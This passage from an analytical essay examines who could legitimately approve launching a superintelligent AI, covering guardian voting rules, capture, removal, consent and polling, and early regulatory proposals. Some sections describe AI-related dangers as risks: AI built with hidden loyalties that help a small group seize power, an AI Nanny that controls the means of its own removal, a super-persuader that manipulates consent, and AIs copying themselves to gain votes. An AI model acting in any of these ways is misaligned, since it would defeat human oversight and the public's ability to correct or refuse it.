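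One reply is that countries already have constitutions, and a parliament that can appoint judges and generals under an existing constitution can appoint guardians too. But this depends on the authority of the people who wrote the constitution, which was sometimes doubtful. In 1787 the American Congress called a convention to revise the Articles of Confederation, which required every state to agree to any change. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution and declared that it would take effect once nine of the thirteen states approved it. It has worked well enough since then that hardly anyone objects now. But there is no world constitution under which guardians could be appointed for a decision that affects everybody.

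The regress can also end in a circle of institutions with nobody at the top. Academies could nominate the guardians, a legislature appoint them, a court remove them, and an assembly drawn by lot review their conduct. Hibbard's 2003 proposal included part of this arrangement, with academies to oversee the reviews, courts to settle disputes, and an elected government that had to answer to a strong public movement. A circle is safe only while its parts are independent, because a party that wins the legislature, fills the court and pays for the assembly is at the top.

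The remaining reply is that people may come to accept guardians whom nobody properly authorised, as Americans accepted their constitution. Goertzel told readers who disliked the Nanny that they might "enjoy it tremendously when it comes to pass". Such acceptance is meaningful only if people could have refused. Americans could amend their constitution, and did so almost at once, but nobody could amend the Nanny. An AI with so much influence over daily life could also make people content with almost anything. So this reply is fairly convincing for human guardians whom the public can remove, but weak for an AI that the public can't remove.

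### Nine votes

Suppose a country has found nine guardians who each judge a proposed launch correctly 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The results depend heavily on how many must vote yes before the launch can go ahead.

| Votes needed to launch | Chance of blocking a good launch | Chance of approving a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in a trillion | 37% |
| 5 (a majority) | 0.003% | 0.003% |
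| 7 | 0.8% | 1 in 39 million |
| 9 (unanimity) | 37% | 2 in a trillion |

Requiring unanimity has the same drawback as it did for the ten labs, since any one guardian can wrongly block a good launch. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent. Under majority rule, the body makes a wrong decision only if five or more members err at once. There are 126 ways to pick five guardians out of nine, so the chance of exactly five errors is 126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.0032 percent. Including six or more errors raises the total to 0.0033 percent, about one in 30,000. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that if the members of a group are each right more often than not, and err independently, a majority of them is right more often than any one of them, and larger groups do better still.

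If a dangerous launch could kill everyone, a one-in-30,000 chance may still be too high. Requiring seven votes looks like a good compromise because it makes a dangerous launch more than a thousand times less likely and blocks fewer than one good launch in a hundred.

But guardians, like labs, will share some of their mistakes. They will probably all read the same safety report, probably written by the lab. Suppose the report misleads all of them in 4 percent of cases, and separate mistakes bring each guardian's total error rate to 5 percent, as before. The chance that a majority approves a dangerous launch is now 4 percent, about 1,200 times what it was. Requiring unanimity doesn't help, because the report misleads all nine at once, so the chance of a wrong approval is still 4 percent. That is only slightly better than the 5 percent error rate of a single guardian.

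Shared interests can do even more damage. Under majority rule, if three of the nine members hope to work for the lab and will approve anything it proposes, a dangerous launch needs only two mistaken votes from the six honest members, which has a 3.3 percent chance of happening. If five members want jobs, the lab always gets approval. The seven-vote rule is safer, because even with five such members the lab must still deceive two of the four honest ones, which has a 1.4 percent chance of happening. Unanimity would protect people better still against members who favour the lab, but a single member working for a rival could then block every launch.

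Making the guardians more independent of one another would therefore be more useful than adding a tenth. Some of them could have their own staff and run their own tests, so that one misleading document couldn't deceive everybody. The guardians could also vote in secret before and after discussing the case, to show whether the discussion had changed minds or only made people conform. Mixing the methods of selection would help too. Nine academicians may have had the same teachers, and nine people drawn by lot will hear the same witnesses, but a body with some of each is less likely to share a blind spot.

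### How guardians could abuse the office

Regulators can start to favour the companies they regulate, usually without being bribed, because they spend their days with the companies' engineers, rely on them for information, and may want to work with them later. Economists call this capture. The inspectors Hibbard wanted to place in design teams would be very exposed to it, and so would the outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access in September 2026. People who share an office with the designers will learn far more than people who read reports, but they will also find it harder to make decisions that badly hurt their colleagues. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do part of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

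Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. Guardians have good reasons to keep some things confidential, such as a method for building a dangerous AI. But people who only ever hear one side in private may get used to agreeing with it. The special American court that rules on intelligence surveillance usually hears only from the government, behind closed doors. From 1979 to 2012 it turned down 11 of roughly 34,000 applications. That figure somewhat understates the judges' scrutiny, because officials often changed or withdrew weak applications before the court ruled. Outsiders can't tell from the total whether the court was careful or compliant.

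The worst abuse would be for guardians to use the AI to take power themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why AI could make this easier. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and many others, some of whom could refuse to help. If AI can do their work, a very small group may no longer need them. The report describes three dangers. Leaders could fill the army and the government with AI that is openly loyal to them. Developers could build AI with secret loyalties that stay hidden until the AI is in use everywhere. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

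The report focuses on heads of state and the leaders of AI projects, but the last danger applies to guardians too. If they refuse a launch and keep the AI in a government building for further study, the public is safe from the lab, but the nine guardians now have private access to the most capable system in the world. They might first use it for something harmless, such as checking a rival lab's safety case, and then discover that it can also help them keep their jobs.

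Davidson and his colleagues recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, forbidding them to help with coups, and dividing access to the most powerful capabilities among several groups. Guardians should therefore be able to test a system but not put it to work. A different institution could hold the computers, and both it and the guardians could record every question anyone asked the AI.

### Ending a guardian's power

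A fixed term is the gentlest way to remove a guardian. Judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve for twelve years and can't be re-elected, so they have less reason to please the politicians who elected them. If nine guardians each served nine years, with one leaving every year, a government that lasted four years could appoint only four of them, one short of a majority. But AI changes quickly. A guardian leaving now after nine years would have taken office in December 2017, before the first GPT model. Shorter terms would bring in people who understood the current technology, but a single government could then appoint more of them, and more former guardians would be looking for work. Banning former guardians from joining AI companies for some years would help with the second problem if they also received a decent pension.

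Some guardians will need to be removed sooner. The law could allow removal for bribery, serious neglect or misuse of the AI, but not for an unpopular vote, and it could leave the decision to a court. It should also ensure that a dismissal never makes a launch easier. Suppose a launch needs seven votes out of nine, and the president dismisses the three guardians who oppose it. If the rule still requires seven votes, the remaining six can't approve the launch. The president might then appoint three friends, so new guardians shouldn't be able to vote on a launch that was already under consideration when they arrived.

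Guardians can also abuse their office by refusing every launch. They may enjoy the power, or fear that people will blame them for a disaster but not for a delay. Hibbard expected disputes over his rule to go before a court, with lawyers for both sides and expert witnesses. Judges aren't well placed to decide whether an AI is safe, but they can decide whether the guardians followed their own rules, considered the evidence and used one of the permitted grounds for refusal. The AI should stay off during the appeal, because a court may never be able to reverse a wrong launch.

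A court can't review a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Guardians should publish their reasons, including the votes and any dissent, and give the court a confidential version with the technical details. Publication would also let the public see patterns, such as a member who always rules in favor of the same company. An assembly drawn by lot could use the published reasons when reviewing the guardians' conduct.

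Expiry dates help limit powers that officials claim to need only for a while, but they often fail because renewal is easy. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set sixteen of them to expire at the end of 2005. It later made fourteen of them permanent. A stricter law could require a larger majority for each renewal than for the one before.

If the guardians' whole authority lapsed because a deadlocked legislature failed to renew it, every lab would be free to launch. The ban on launching without permission should therefore have no end date, but approvals and emergency powers should expire. For instance, an approval that lasts for one generation of models requires the lab to return to the guardians before it builds the next.

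An AI guardian is the hardest kind to remove on schedule. Goertzel gave his Nanny 200 years, but *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), the journal version of his argument, also considers one designed to prevent the Singularity for ever, so whoever builds it could choose to set no time limit. When a human guardian's term ends, her staff stop taking her orders and the guards stop letting her in. The Nanny would control the robots that might otherwise enforce its removal, so it would leave office only if it still had the goal of doing so.

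## What would make the decision legitimate

Even if a country chose its guardians well and promptly dismissed the bad ones, they might still have no right to decide the future of the rest of the world. A decision is legitimate in the normative sense if whoever made it had the right to make it, and in the descriptive sense if the people it affects accept it as rightful. A decision that is legitimate in both senses can still be a terrible mistake.

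In 2003, for example, Hibbard drafted a law that would have required every powerful learning machine to start with only one goal, human happiness, which it would recognise from faces, voices and body language. In a reply that Hibbard quotes, Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy this goal too. Even if Congress had rightfully passed the law by a large majority after years of open debate, and nearly everyone had welcomed it, the law would have killed the people who welcomed it if Yudkowsky was right.

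The reverse can happen too. Suppose a programmer secretly launches an AI that has a one in five chance of killing everyone, and it cures every disease instead. Most people would probably forgive her, and many would be grateful, but she had no right to risk their lives.

### Participation, procedure and results

The right to decide might come from participation. On this view, a launch would be legitimate if, say, every adult in the world could vote on it and most voted yes. A commenter on the blog of Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, saw problems with defining democracy as letting people have a say on issues that affect them. One problem is that almost everything affects almost everybody a little. A launch mostly avoids this problem because it could kill any of us.

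Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that participation brings in more information, makes decisions reflect more people's interests, and may be good in itself. They warn that a superintelligent AI could undermine the first two reasons for participation, since it might know more than all of us combined and work out what we want without asking. But guardians deciding whether to launch such an AI don't have it yet, so all three reasons still apply to them.

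Someone who cares more about fair procedure would look at how the guardians reached their decision. The guardians might follow published rules, hear both the lab and its critics, exclude anyone with a financial interest, and explain their verdict. A lab that lost could then have grounds to accept the verdict even if it thought the verdict was wrong. But fairness can't be enough by itself. The philosopher David Estlund points out that tossing a coin is perfectly fair, and hardly anyone would want to decide a launch that way.

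The lucky programmer can defend the launch only by pointing to its good results. A surgeon can argue more convincingly from results by citing hundreds of successful operations, but nobody has a record of launching superintelligences, and a single failure might leave no chance to try again. Before the launch, guardians can offer only reasons to expect a good result, and people will disagree about those reasons.

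Giving everyone a say in AI development can be very different from following democratic procedure, as a question Yudkowsky asked at the 2007 Singularity Summit shows. A speaker had called for the democratic, multinational development of AI. Yudkowsky recalls in *Applause Lights*, from Read the Sequences, that he asked the speaker to compare two projects. In one, a consortium of democratic republics develops AI with the usual politicking, and some interest groups do much better than others. In the other, "rebel nerds" build an AI in a basement and tell it to poll everyone in the world, dropping phones to people who don't have them, and do whatever the majority says.

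The nerds offer far more participation, but nobody authorised them to build the AI, choose the questions or give a majority power over minorities. The consortium can more plausibly claim a fair procedure, but it gives most people hardly any say. The speaker proposed the Human Genome Project as a model but couldn't explain how it would settle conflicts between interest groups. Yudkowsky concluded that calling for democracy means very little unless you have in mind some mechanism for resolving conflicts.

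### The dispute of 2003

Hibbard's mechanism was elected government under pressure from a large public movement, and he defended it partly by the results he expected. He thought the Singularity would overturn power relations, and that the people who hold power now would see this coming and try to turn it to their advantage. The public's usual defence against such people is to organise and vote. Hibbard admitted on 11 May that this might not produce safe AI, but he thought unsafe AI was certain without it.

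Hibbard had another argument that doesn't depend on voters making good choices. In a message of 29 May, under the heading "The consent of the governed", he wrote that it is human nature to resist changes that others force on us. He added that anyone who respects humanity enough to want a safe Singularity for it should also respect people enough to involve them and get their consent. The second point concerns people's right to decide rather than whether they would accept the change, so it alone would still apply to a launch that nobody noticed in time to resist.

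When Hibbard warned about movements that despise ordinary people, he compared the Institute's supporters to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. His claim that such movements always end in misery is too strong, but contempt plausibly makes misery more likely. Leaders who think other people's opinions are worthless will ignore their complaints, which are one of the main ways to find out that a plan is hurting people.

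The charge of contempt fits Samantha Atkins better than it fits Yudkowsky. In the message Hibbard gives as an example, she complains that most Americans believe in demons and barely understand simple algebra. This is weak evidence that they should have no say, since a patient doesn't need algebra to refuse an operation. Yudkowsky, in the extract Hibbard gives from his message, criticizes Congress instead, calling it "not capable of understanding how little it knows".

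Yudkowsky's argument seems to be that a subtle error in a self-improving AI could kill everyone, that legislators can't recognise such errors, and that their faith in democracy makes them too confident to notice that they can't. If legislators controlled the design, they would probably choose a fatal one. He thought Hibbard's happiness law had just proved the point. The argument, like his case against review boards, is stronger against people who dictate a design than against inspectors who can only reject one, and it doesn't show that the Institute has the right to decide instead. Hibbard also noted that the government had found plenty of very clever people for the Manhattan Project.

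They really differed over a premise in Yudkowsky's reply of 10 May, which Hibbard keeps on his website: "There is nothing to fight over." Yudkowsky argued that if programmers know how to give an AI any set of values, they can give it values that represent the whole species. He found it hard to believe that anyone capable of this would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or conquest. Less capable people might try, but they would lose control of the AI and die along with everyone else. On this view, the outcome is either good for everybody or bad for everybody, so only the builders' competence matters.

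Yudkowsky rejected six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making. The last was that society and the builders have a conflict of interest that matters more than the builders' greater competence. Otherwise, he wrote, "there's nothing worth voting on". Hibbard answered the next day that there would be such conflicts. An AI that maximised profit might empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one that sought military victory might kill a lot of people.

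The choice between an expert lab and a public project can depend on how likely the lab's owners are to be selfish. As a rough example, an expert lab might have a 90 percent chance of giving an AI the values it intends, while a public project has a 70 percent chance but always intends the good of everyone. If there is a one in three chance that the lab's owners mean to serve only themselves, the lab's chance of producing an AI that is good for everyone falls from 90 to 60 percent. People should prefer the lab if the chance of selfish owners is below about 22 percent, and the public project if it is higher. Yudkowsky thought that chance was close to zero for anyone able to succeed, while Hibbard thought it was close to one.

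Experience so far supports Hibbard's view that an AI can serve narrow interests. Companies already train models to follow different rules and to work for whoever is paying, although the models don't always comply. Nobody knows whether owners could keep this control over an AI that had rewritten itself many times. If they couldn't, Yudkowsky was right that people who fight over its values are "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". But selfish owners might not believe him, and then everyone else would still need a way to stop them, so there is something worth voting on even if he was right about the technology.

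### Guardians and their critics

Yudkowsky's trust in the ablest researchers has old precedents. In the *Republic*, Plato imagines a ship whose owner is strong but short-sighted, rather deaf and ignorant of navigation. The sailors fight over the helm and dismiss the one true navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato wanted philosophers to rule after decades of training, and to own no private property so that they would have little to gain from power. IEET's *Problems of Transhumanism* recounts that many Enlightenment thinkers had similar sympathies. Voltaire said he would rather obey one lion than two hundred rats of his own species, and others hoped for "enlightened despots" whose right to rule would come from pursuing their people's interests.

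The political scientist Robert Dahl called this kind of government guardianship, and considered it the perennial alternative to democracy. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) he argued that Americans had in effect handed the most important decisions about nuclear weapons to a small group of guardians. His main objection was that such decisions need moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and that being good at one doesn't make you good at the other. Engineers can estimate how much safer a launch would be after five more years of testing, but they need moral judgement to decide whether the extra safety is worth the lives of people who will die of disease in the meantime.

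Dahl also distinguished between letting an expert decide and giving up the power to overrule her. A patient can follow a doctor's advice for years and still be free to dismiss her. The public could treat guardians the same way, but it would have to use its power before the guardians approved a launch, because overruling them afterwards might have no effect.

Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that even if the guardians also had excellent moral judgement, this wouldn't give them the right to rule, because a person can be right without being anyone else's boss. In his view, the justification for power has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. On the SL4 list, for example, Yudkowsky called Hibbard's architecture "invariably fatal", while Hibbard thought that leaving AI unregulated, as he understood the Institute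 to want, would almost certainly be unsafe. An outsider had no neutral way to tell which of them was the expert. Estlund still cares about good decisions, and defends democracy partly because he thinks it makes them more reliably than chance would.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that one person normally has authority over another if obeying her helps him act on the reasons he already has better than his own judgement would. An AI lab already has an overwhelming reason not to kill everyone. If it judges launches correctly 95 percent of the time and the guardians do so 99 percent of the time, it will serve its own purposes better by obeying them. This partly answers Estlund's objection, because the guardians' authority comes from the lab's own reasons as well as from the guardians' knowledge.

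Raz accepted that such authority varies from person to person, and suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. Yudkowsky could have claimed the same exemption for a brilliant AI programmer. But every lab will think it qualifies, including those that are wrong. The unilateralist's curse therefore gives even a very good lab a reason to support a rule that binds them all.

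Raz's argument supports a refusal much better than an approval. When guardians forbid a launch, they give an order to a few labs that already have good reasons to obey it. Permitting a launch exposes billions of people to a risk without ordering anyone to do anything, and an account of when people should obey doesn't establish when others may endanger them. Guardians therefore need a stronger justification for approving a launch than for refusing one. A refusal can also do harm, since it might deprive sick people of a cure or let a more reckless lab launch first, but it leaves people free to change their minds later.

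### Predicting consent

Yudkowsky's CEV seems to offer that justification, because the AI would act only on people's predicted wishes. If it predicted that they would reject the whole scheme, it would replace itself with something they wanted, or shut down. In the CEV paper, Yudkowsky calls this an escape hatch and promises that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now".

Yudkowsky also responds to an imaginary critic, Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world and complains that CEV is unfair to him. He replies that anyone who doesn't know whether the programmers will favour Dennis or somebody else should want them to ignore all such claims. This is a strong argument for counting people equally once the AI is running, but it doesn't show that the programmers have the right to start it.

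The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical agreement isn't an agreement. Suppose you would have sold me a painting for $100 on Monday, but discovered on Tuesday that it was valuable. The fact that you would have said yes on Monday doesn't entitle me to make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. This example doesn't apply to CEV, which predicts what people would accept if they knew more, not less. But a dentist who correctly predicts that you would agree to lose a tooth if you understood the X-ray still has to ask you first, because her prediction gives you a good reason to agree but doesn't count as your agreement.

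Refusal sometimes matters less. Estlund imagines a flight attendant who orders a passenger to help the injured after a crash. The passenger ought to agree, so he can't escape the duty by refusing. A lab might say the same about a launch that was the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But the passenger loses very little by helping, whereas a launch might kill him and his children. It isn't obviously wrong to refuse a gamble like that, even if the odds are good.

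Yudkowsky also considered that people might not want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them. He wrote that the attempt would then fail early, visibly and harmlessly. But the AI would have to predict these people to discover that they objected to being predicted. Asking them would be simpler, and anyone could check the answer. Prediction seems most useful for people nobody can ask, such as infants, and as an extra check on a plan that everyone else has already approved.

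Actual consent can be manipulated. Bostrom and colleagues describe a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into accepting almost any deal. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian looking after that person's interests approved the deal. If a lab used such an AI to campaign for a launch, approval from nine people in ten would do little to show that the launch was legitimate, so it would be better to ask people before anyone has built a super-persuader.

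### Goertzel's three options

Goertzel wanted AI to transform the world, but knew that many people would want a guarantee that they could go on living on Earth as they do now. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, he doubted that anyone could honestly give one. That left three options: lie about the guarantee, try to convince people that the rewards justified the risk, or launch against most people's will.

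He chose to persuade because his ethics valued joy, growth and choice, and only persuasion respected people's choice. He also thought wider support would make success more likely. He therefore favoured making every effort to let people keep their present way of life, since it would be easier to win support for that future. He expected opposition, citing American restrictions on stem cell research and the lawsuits against Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them.

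The case against lying is stronger than Goertzel's brief discussion suggests. People who agree because of a false guarantee have not agreed to what they will actually get. The lie would also hide the risks from outsiders who might have found a way to reduce them.

All three of Goertzel's options end in a launch, though elsewhere in the essay he is willing to build a Singularity Steward instead if research and public discussion make a self-improving AI look too dangerous. He doesn't explain what should happen if he finds the danger acceptable and most people still say no. His ethics don't settle this, because they don't treat choice as an absolute rule. When people's wills conflict, he would side with whoever's choice leads to more happiness and growth. Someone who believed a launch would bring enormous happiness could use this to override almost any refusal. Persuading people counts as asking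 for their consent only if there is a fourth option, which is to stop if persuasion fails.

Goertzel was optimistic that the campaign would succeed, because people have eventually embraced nearly all technologies. But they usually did so after watching others use them, which wouldn't be possible with the Singularity. Hibbard had mentioned an exception the year before, writing that Americans had democratically decided to stop building nuclear power plants. High costs also had a lot to do with that. Even a successful campaign would leave many people unconvinced. Goertzel thought that a majority would satisfy democracy, but if 51 percent of the world's people agreed to a launch, roughly four billion others would face the same risk without having agreed to it.

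### Who has to be asked

The easiest people to consult are the citizens of the country where the lab is, because they already have elections and their government can make the lab obey the result. But if the lab is in the United States, those citizens are only about 4 percent of the people a launch might kill. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still share the risk. They conclude that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well.

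Sharing the benefits might cost little. They calculate that a world economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017 could give everyone $40,000 a year for 5 percent of its output. But a share of the benefits doesn't give people a say in the decision. If I gamble with your savings without asking, giving you half the winnings is better than keeping them all, but I still had no right to place the bet. Compensation also reaches people only if the launch succeeds.

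The decision can depend on who is asked, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a launch today has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, ten years of research would cut this to 2 percent, and a successful launch would end death from old age. An 85-year-old with a 15 percent chance of living another ten years has a 90 percent chance of surviving if the launch happens now, but only about 15 percent if it happens after the research. A 20-year-old who is almost certain to live that long has a 90 percent chance if the launch happens now and about 97 percent if it happens later. If people voted purely in their own interest, an electorate of retired people would therefore choose to launch now, while an electorate of students would choose to wait.

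Future people have the most at stake, and nobody can ask them what they want. Bostrom and colleagues mention estimates of 10³⁵ future human lives, so if guardians' votes were weighted by the number of future people, whoever claimed to speak for them would always outvote the living. The launch would also affect which people are ever born. Arbital's version of CEV counts only people who exist now. Yudkowsky gave a reason for this in 2004: at least some key decisions are rightfully ours, though future generations should be able to rethink them. That suggests giving somebody the narrower job of opposing, on behalf of future people, any launch that would make later correction impossible. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't block anything.

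AIs may have a claim too, if some of them have interests of their own. Bostrom and colleagues point out that an AI with a vote could copy itself to get more votes. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new ones, or let people with enough computing power decide elections by running more copies. Guardians would be wise to settle this before a launch, because copying could make it hard to count the voters afterward.

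Wide consultation takes time, which creates a conflict among the criteria that Bostrom and colleagues propose for governing superintelligence. They want whoever is in charge to be wise, technically competent and able to adapt old rules to new circumstances, but also to decide quickly and carry out decisions worldwide. As an alternative to fast decisions, they suggest slowing AI development until slower institutions can keep up. This seems the better choice for a launch, provided rivals must slow down too.

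### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the organisers define as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 22 October 2025). The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in".

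The early signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at more than 50,000 and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. This shows that the worry isn't confined to one party or profession, but the signatories chose to sign, so their number is weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks.

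One condition concerns whether the decision is correct, and the other whether the public accepts it. Under the statement, the ban would remain if scientists agreed that an AI was safe but most people still didn't want it, or if the public was eager for an AI that frightened the scientists. This is a better rule than one that relies on experts or voters alone, and it makes refusal the default. But the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how many people make the buy-in strong, or who decides that both conditions have been met. An American president could declare them met on the basis of one favourable poll. A lab could also try to win buy-in through advertising, so guardians would need rules about how anyone seeks it.

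### What the polls show

Along with the statement, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 US adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the status quo, which the Institute described as fast and unregulated. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

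The 64 percent combines two different opinions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30 percent said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34 percent would allow it once somebody had confirmed that it could be made safe and controlled. (Transformer disclosed that the Institute funds its publisher.) So even if scientists proved that a superintelligence was safe, three in ten Americans might still object.

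The organisers claimed more than this supports. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent from 100, which counts people with no opinion as opponents. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, said that the developers hadn't been "asking humanity if this is OK" and that the Institute had, though it had asked only Americans.

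The survey's less famous results may be more relevant to legitimacy. International bodies were among respondents' top choices for who should determine how advanced AI develops (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Most respondents also expected somebody to develop superhuman AI anyway. People who think they can't stop something may put up with it quietly, and a government could easily mistake their silence for consent.

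Other surveys have found similar caution. In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 US adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI down, or develop AI as fast as possible even if this meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules. That question is better than most because it presents a tradeoff. But in a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 US adults, published in April 2025, about six in ten had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. A government body that refused a launch might therefore be doing what most people wanted and still struggle to win their trust.

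University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026) examined whether people feel they influence the development of AI, a question closer to Hibbard's concern. It found that US adults had mixed views about what AI would mean for society. In 2005 Hibbard predicted that anyone who campaigned to prevent others from creating AI would probably lose the argument, because voters would enjoy the benefits of increasingly intelligent systems. The polls suggest that he underestimated how many people would like the tools they have but not want a superintelligence.

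If a law defined strong buy-in as support from two-thirds of the public, the choice of pollster could decide whether the condition was met. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55 percent of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Another survey, with a very similar question, found 70 percent support.

Consent also has to be specific. People who approve of superhuman AI "once it is safe" haven't said how safe. One might accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and another a one-in-a-hundred chance. A more useful poll would describe a specific launch, give the experts' range of estimates for the risk, explain what would probably happen if the launch were refused, and ask people in many countries. Even then, respondents would know that their answers weren't binding, and most would have thought about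 the subject for only a few minutes.

For these reasons, a poll is better at disproving consent than at establishing it. If a government claimed that its citizens had agreed to a launch, a careful survey in which two-thirds objected would be strong evidence that they hadn't. If two-thirds approved, the government could probably win a vote, but it would still have to hold one, and the remaining third would still not have agreed.

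## The legal powers an oversight body would need

Even guardians elected by a worldwide vote would need legal powers to make a lab do anything. In a May 2003 message that Hibbard quotes, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write a law that used such powers well. He said that every supporter of AI regulation he had talked to had so far failed to name a single regulation, in enough detail for a government to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity.

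Yudkowsky had given his reasons two years earlier in *Creating Friendly AI*. He predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", because officials could in practice enforce only crude restraints like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Inspectors could check that a project had installed a particular feature, but not that its programmers understood what the feature was for. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code (code divided into self-contained parts). A programmer who didn't grasp the idea would write code that looked modular but wasn't. He concluded that no law could both guarantee a Friendly AI and set requirements that a court could objectively check.

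The challenge of 2003 is easier to meet because the regulation only has to improve the odds. We have good reason to enforce speed limits even though they don't guarantee that drivers will arrive alive.

### Hibbard's rule

Hibbard answered three days later. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement, and expected professionals to improve on his draft. Under the draft, any machine that learned and could perform at least N mathematical operations per second would have to start with human happiness as its only "reinforcement value", meaning what its training rewards. A machine counted as learning if its responses to inputs changed over time.

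He guessed that N should be about 10¹⁵. This was supposed to be high enough to leave ordinary computing unregulated and low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a person. The rule would not apply to most weather models, however fast they ran, because they don't learn. The owner of a "mundane" learning program above the limit could apply for an exemption, and inspectors would verify how the owner used the program.

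Hibbard's limit, N, of 10¹⁵ operations per second is now outdated. Yudkowsky put the speed of a single chip in March 2001 at around 10⁹ operations per second, so reaching N would have taken about a million chips. Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear first in facilities like one he linked to, which ran at 4 × 10¹³, a twenty-fifth of his limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision that labs commonly use for training, by its maker's specifications. A university department with one H100 would therefore need an exemption, and officials would spend most of their time on such cases rather than on data centres with 100,000 H100s, which would exceed the limit 100,000 times over.

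Hibbard saw that the limit could also be too high. He listed as a "wild card" the possibility that Goertzel's Novamente might reach human-level intelligence at 10¹¹ operations per second, ten thousand times below the limit. Newer laws mostly base their thresholds on the total operations used to train a model instead of the machine's speed. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which a machine running at N would take about 3,000 years to perform. That threshold will become outdated too, so a law should let an agency change it without waiting for the legislature.

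### A goal written into law

The required goal was a bigger problem than the number. Yudkowsky objected that tiny mannequins would satisfy it, and Hibbard replied that this confused intelligence with reflex. He argued that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions, so he expected it to connect happiness with family life, food, freedom, useful work and friends. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to replace her with "a doll and a tape recording".

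The example doesn't help Hibbard much, because he presumably cared about his wife as well as the sound. A machine that started with the sound as its only goal would have no obvious reason to reject the recording.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about it again in 2006, after Yudkowsky used the idea as a cautionary example in a draft book chapter and asked whether the galaxy would end up covered in molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, answered that such pictures wouldn't fool a superintelligence, because it would recognise human expressions better than people do. In *Reply to AIRisk* he called the scenario contradictory, because the AI would have to be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky (2006) replied in the same thread that the AI doesn't read over its code and hand it back if it does the wrong thing, because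 "The AI *is* the code." While the AI is weak, it can't make trillions of smiley faces, so nobody has a reason to train it not to, and by the time it can, it is too late to correct it.

Yudkowsky made the stronger argument in this exchange. An AI might be able to tell the two kinds of face apart perfectly and still have a goal that either kind would satisfy. This doesn't prove that Hibbard's training method would produce such a goal, but it removes the contradiction.

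In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard gave up the idea for a different reason. He now thought the AI would alter people to make them easier to satisfy, and he called the argument about smiley faces moot. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*. If Congress had made either design compulsory in 2003, within ten years the law would have required something its inventor had rejected. This supports Yudkowsky's warning that giving official backing to one theory would hold back better ones. A statute should therefore set out powers and procedures, and leave technical standards to people who can revise them.

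Yudkowsky came close to meeting his own challenge when he told Hibbard that he would ban Hibbard's design if he were in the habit of promoting regulations. By his own reckoning, that ban would have improved the odds, and it wouldn't have required Congress to know how to build a safe AI.

### Licences and the burden of proof

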